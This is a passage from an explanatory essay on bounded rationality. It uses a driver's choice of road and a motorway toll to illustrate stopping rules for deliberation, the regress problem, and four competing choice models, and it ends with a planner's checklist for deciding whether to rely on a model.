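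*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a simple version of the stopping rule, which is to continue while the expected improvement from the next unit of thought exceeds its cost. On the relaxed morning, the third minute would add 0.10 and cost 0.15, so she stops after two. But this rule can make her stop too early. If the first two minutes achieved nothing and the third brought the whole gain of 0.8, she would never start, even though all three minutes together would cost only 0.45.

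In *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, Colombo (2020) finds resource-rationality convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard of rationality. One reason for caution is that it takes an agent's limits as given. If the driver never listens to traffic reports because she is stubborn, her choices may be the best available to someone with that limit, but we can still criticise her stubbornness.

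### The regress, and costs that explain too much

The driver needs the numbers in the table to decide how long to think, but working them out also takes thought. She would then have to decide how long to spend working them out, and so on. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) argues that optimising an unfamiliar problem leads to an infinite regress, and quotes the economist Reinhard Selten's warning that bounded rationality "should not be confused with optimization under cognitive constraints".

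The word "unfamiliar" matters here because, after 200 mornings, the driver may have learned that two minutes is about right, and an engineer can set a satnav's time limit by testing it. Neither the driver nor the satnav then has to solve the larger problem on the day. But the modeller needs evidence that learning or design has found a good rule, and such evidence may not exist for someone buying her first house.

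Another danger is that a modeller can explain any behaviour by assuming enough limits on the agent. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) makes this point about theories of how people process language. A theorist who doesn't specify people's limits in advance can attribute any departure from the optimum to some limit afterwards. The paper proposes identifying the limits on independent grounds, such as what we know about memory.

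For example, the effort of working out the better road can't explain why the driver takes the motorway on Monday, because on Sunday she thought it over and agreed that the back road was better. A modeller could instead include the effort of overriding a habit, but he should measure that effort in some other situation before using it to explain this one. For language models, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes randomly varying how much computation a model may use on the same question, which would show directly how much the extra thought is worth.

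### Four models of the same choice

The economist Dani Rodrik describes economics as a collection of models, from which an economist selects or adapts one for the problem at hand. Suppose the problem is to predict which road someone will take as the motorway toll changes from day to day. The motorway saves time, and we have four models of how the choice is made:

- **Expected utility:** the time saved is worth £2 to the driver.
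- **Habit:** she always takes the back road.
- **Incomplete preferences:** she can't value the time more precisely than between £1 and £3. If she has no preference, she takes the same road as the day before.
- **Subagents:** Ann and Ben share a car. The time is worth £3 to Ann and £1 to Ben, and they change roads only if both want to.

| Model | Day 1: £4 | Day 2: £2.50 | Day 3: 50p | Day 4: £2.50 | Day 5: £4 |
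|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Back road | Back road | Motorway | Back road | Back road |
| Habit | Back road | Back road | Back road | Back road | Back road |
| Incomplete preferences | Back road | Back road | Motorway | Motorway | Back road |
| Subagents | Back road | Back road | Motorway | Motorway | Back road |

The habit model is the simplest, and it will probably predict best when the toll rarely changes or drivers don't check it. It is sometimes compatible with expected utility because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, a habit can be a way of reliably choosing the best option with little effort. The two models then predict different choices only on unusual days, such as day 3.

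Day 4 is the test for incomplete preferences, since the toll is the same as on day 2 but the driver takes a different road. A model with incomplete preferences needs two numbers and a rule for what she does when she has no preference. The extra complexity is most likely to be worthwhile when the options are very different, such as losing one's hearing and losing the ability to walk. For a daily toll, a single value of time may be close enough.

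The subagent model makes the same predictions as the model with incomplete preferences until one of the couple is away. If Ben is ill on day 2, Ann takes the motorway. The subagent model is therefore useful for couples, company boards and other groups whose members we can observe separately. For a single person, it adds nothing to the model with incomplete preferences unless we can tell when each subagent is in charge.

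An expected-utility model can also match the third row if it includes the nuisance of changing roads. Suppose the time saved is worth £2, the driver would pay £1 to avoid changing roads, and she looks only one day ahead. She then switches to the motorway when the toll is below £1 and back when it is above £3. We can distinguish this model from incomplete preferences by announcing a lasting cut in the toll from £4 to £1.50 and observing a driver who plans ahead. If only the nuisance is stopping her, she gains 50p a day by switching, which makes up for the nuisance in two days. If she has a preferential gap, she still has no preference for the motorway, however long the cut lasts.

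### A check before using the model

Suppose a planner is considering cutting the toll from £4 to £2.50 for a year, to reduce traffic through a village on the back road. There are 10,000 drivers on that road, and the cut is worthwhile if at least 2,000 of them switch. She assumes that each driver maximises expected utility, and that the values they place on the time saved are spread evenly between nothing and £4. The model then predicts that 3,750 will switch. She can decide whether to rely on the model by answering four questions.

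| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What is the model for? | Deciding whether at least 2,000 drivers will switch |
| What range of choices must it cover? | Regular drivers' choices between two roads, at tolls from £2.50 to £4, over one year |
| Which assumption is most likely to fail? | That drivers notice the cut and reconsider their route |
| Would its failure change the conclusion? | Yes, if fewer than 2,000 of the 3,750 respond, or about 53 per cent |

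She doesn't have to settle whether drivers maximise expected utility. She has to find out whether more than 53 per cent of those who would gain from switching will do so, perhaps from a previous toll change or a trial. If 80 per cent respond, 3,000 drivers will switch and the model's error doesn't matter. If only 40 per cent respond, 1,500 will switch, and she needs a model that includes habits. (The even spread of values is also a guess, so she should repeat the calculation with other spreads.)

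She would have to go through the questions again if she used the model for something else. To predict how many drivers would return to the back road when the toll rose again, she would need to know whether they have habits or preferential gaps. To compensate each driver for lost time, she would need to know how much that driver's time was worth, because errors that cancel out in the total would still leave some drivers with too little and others with too much.
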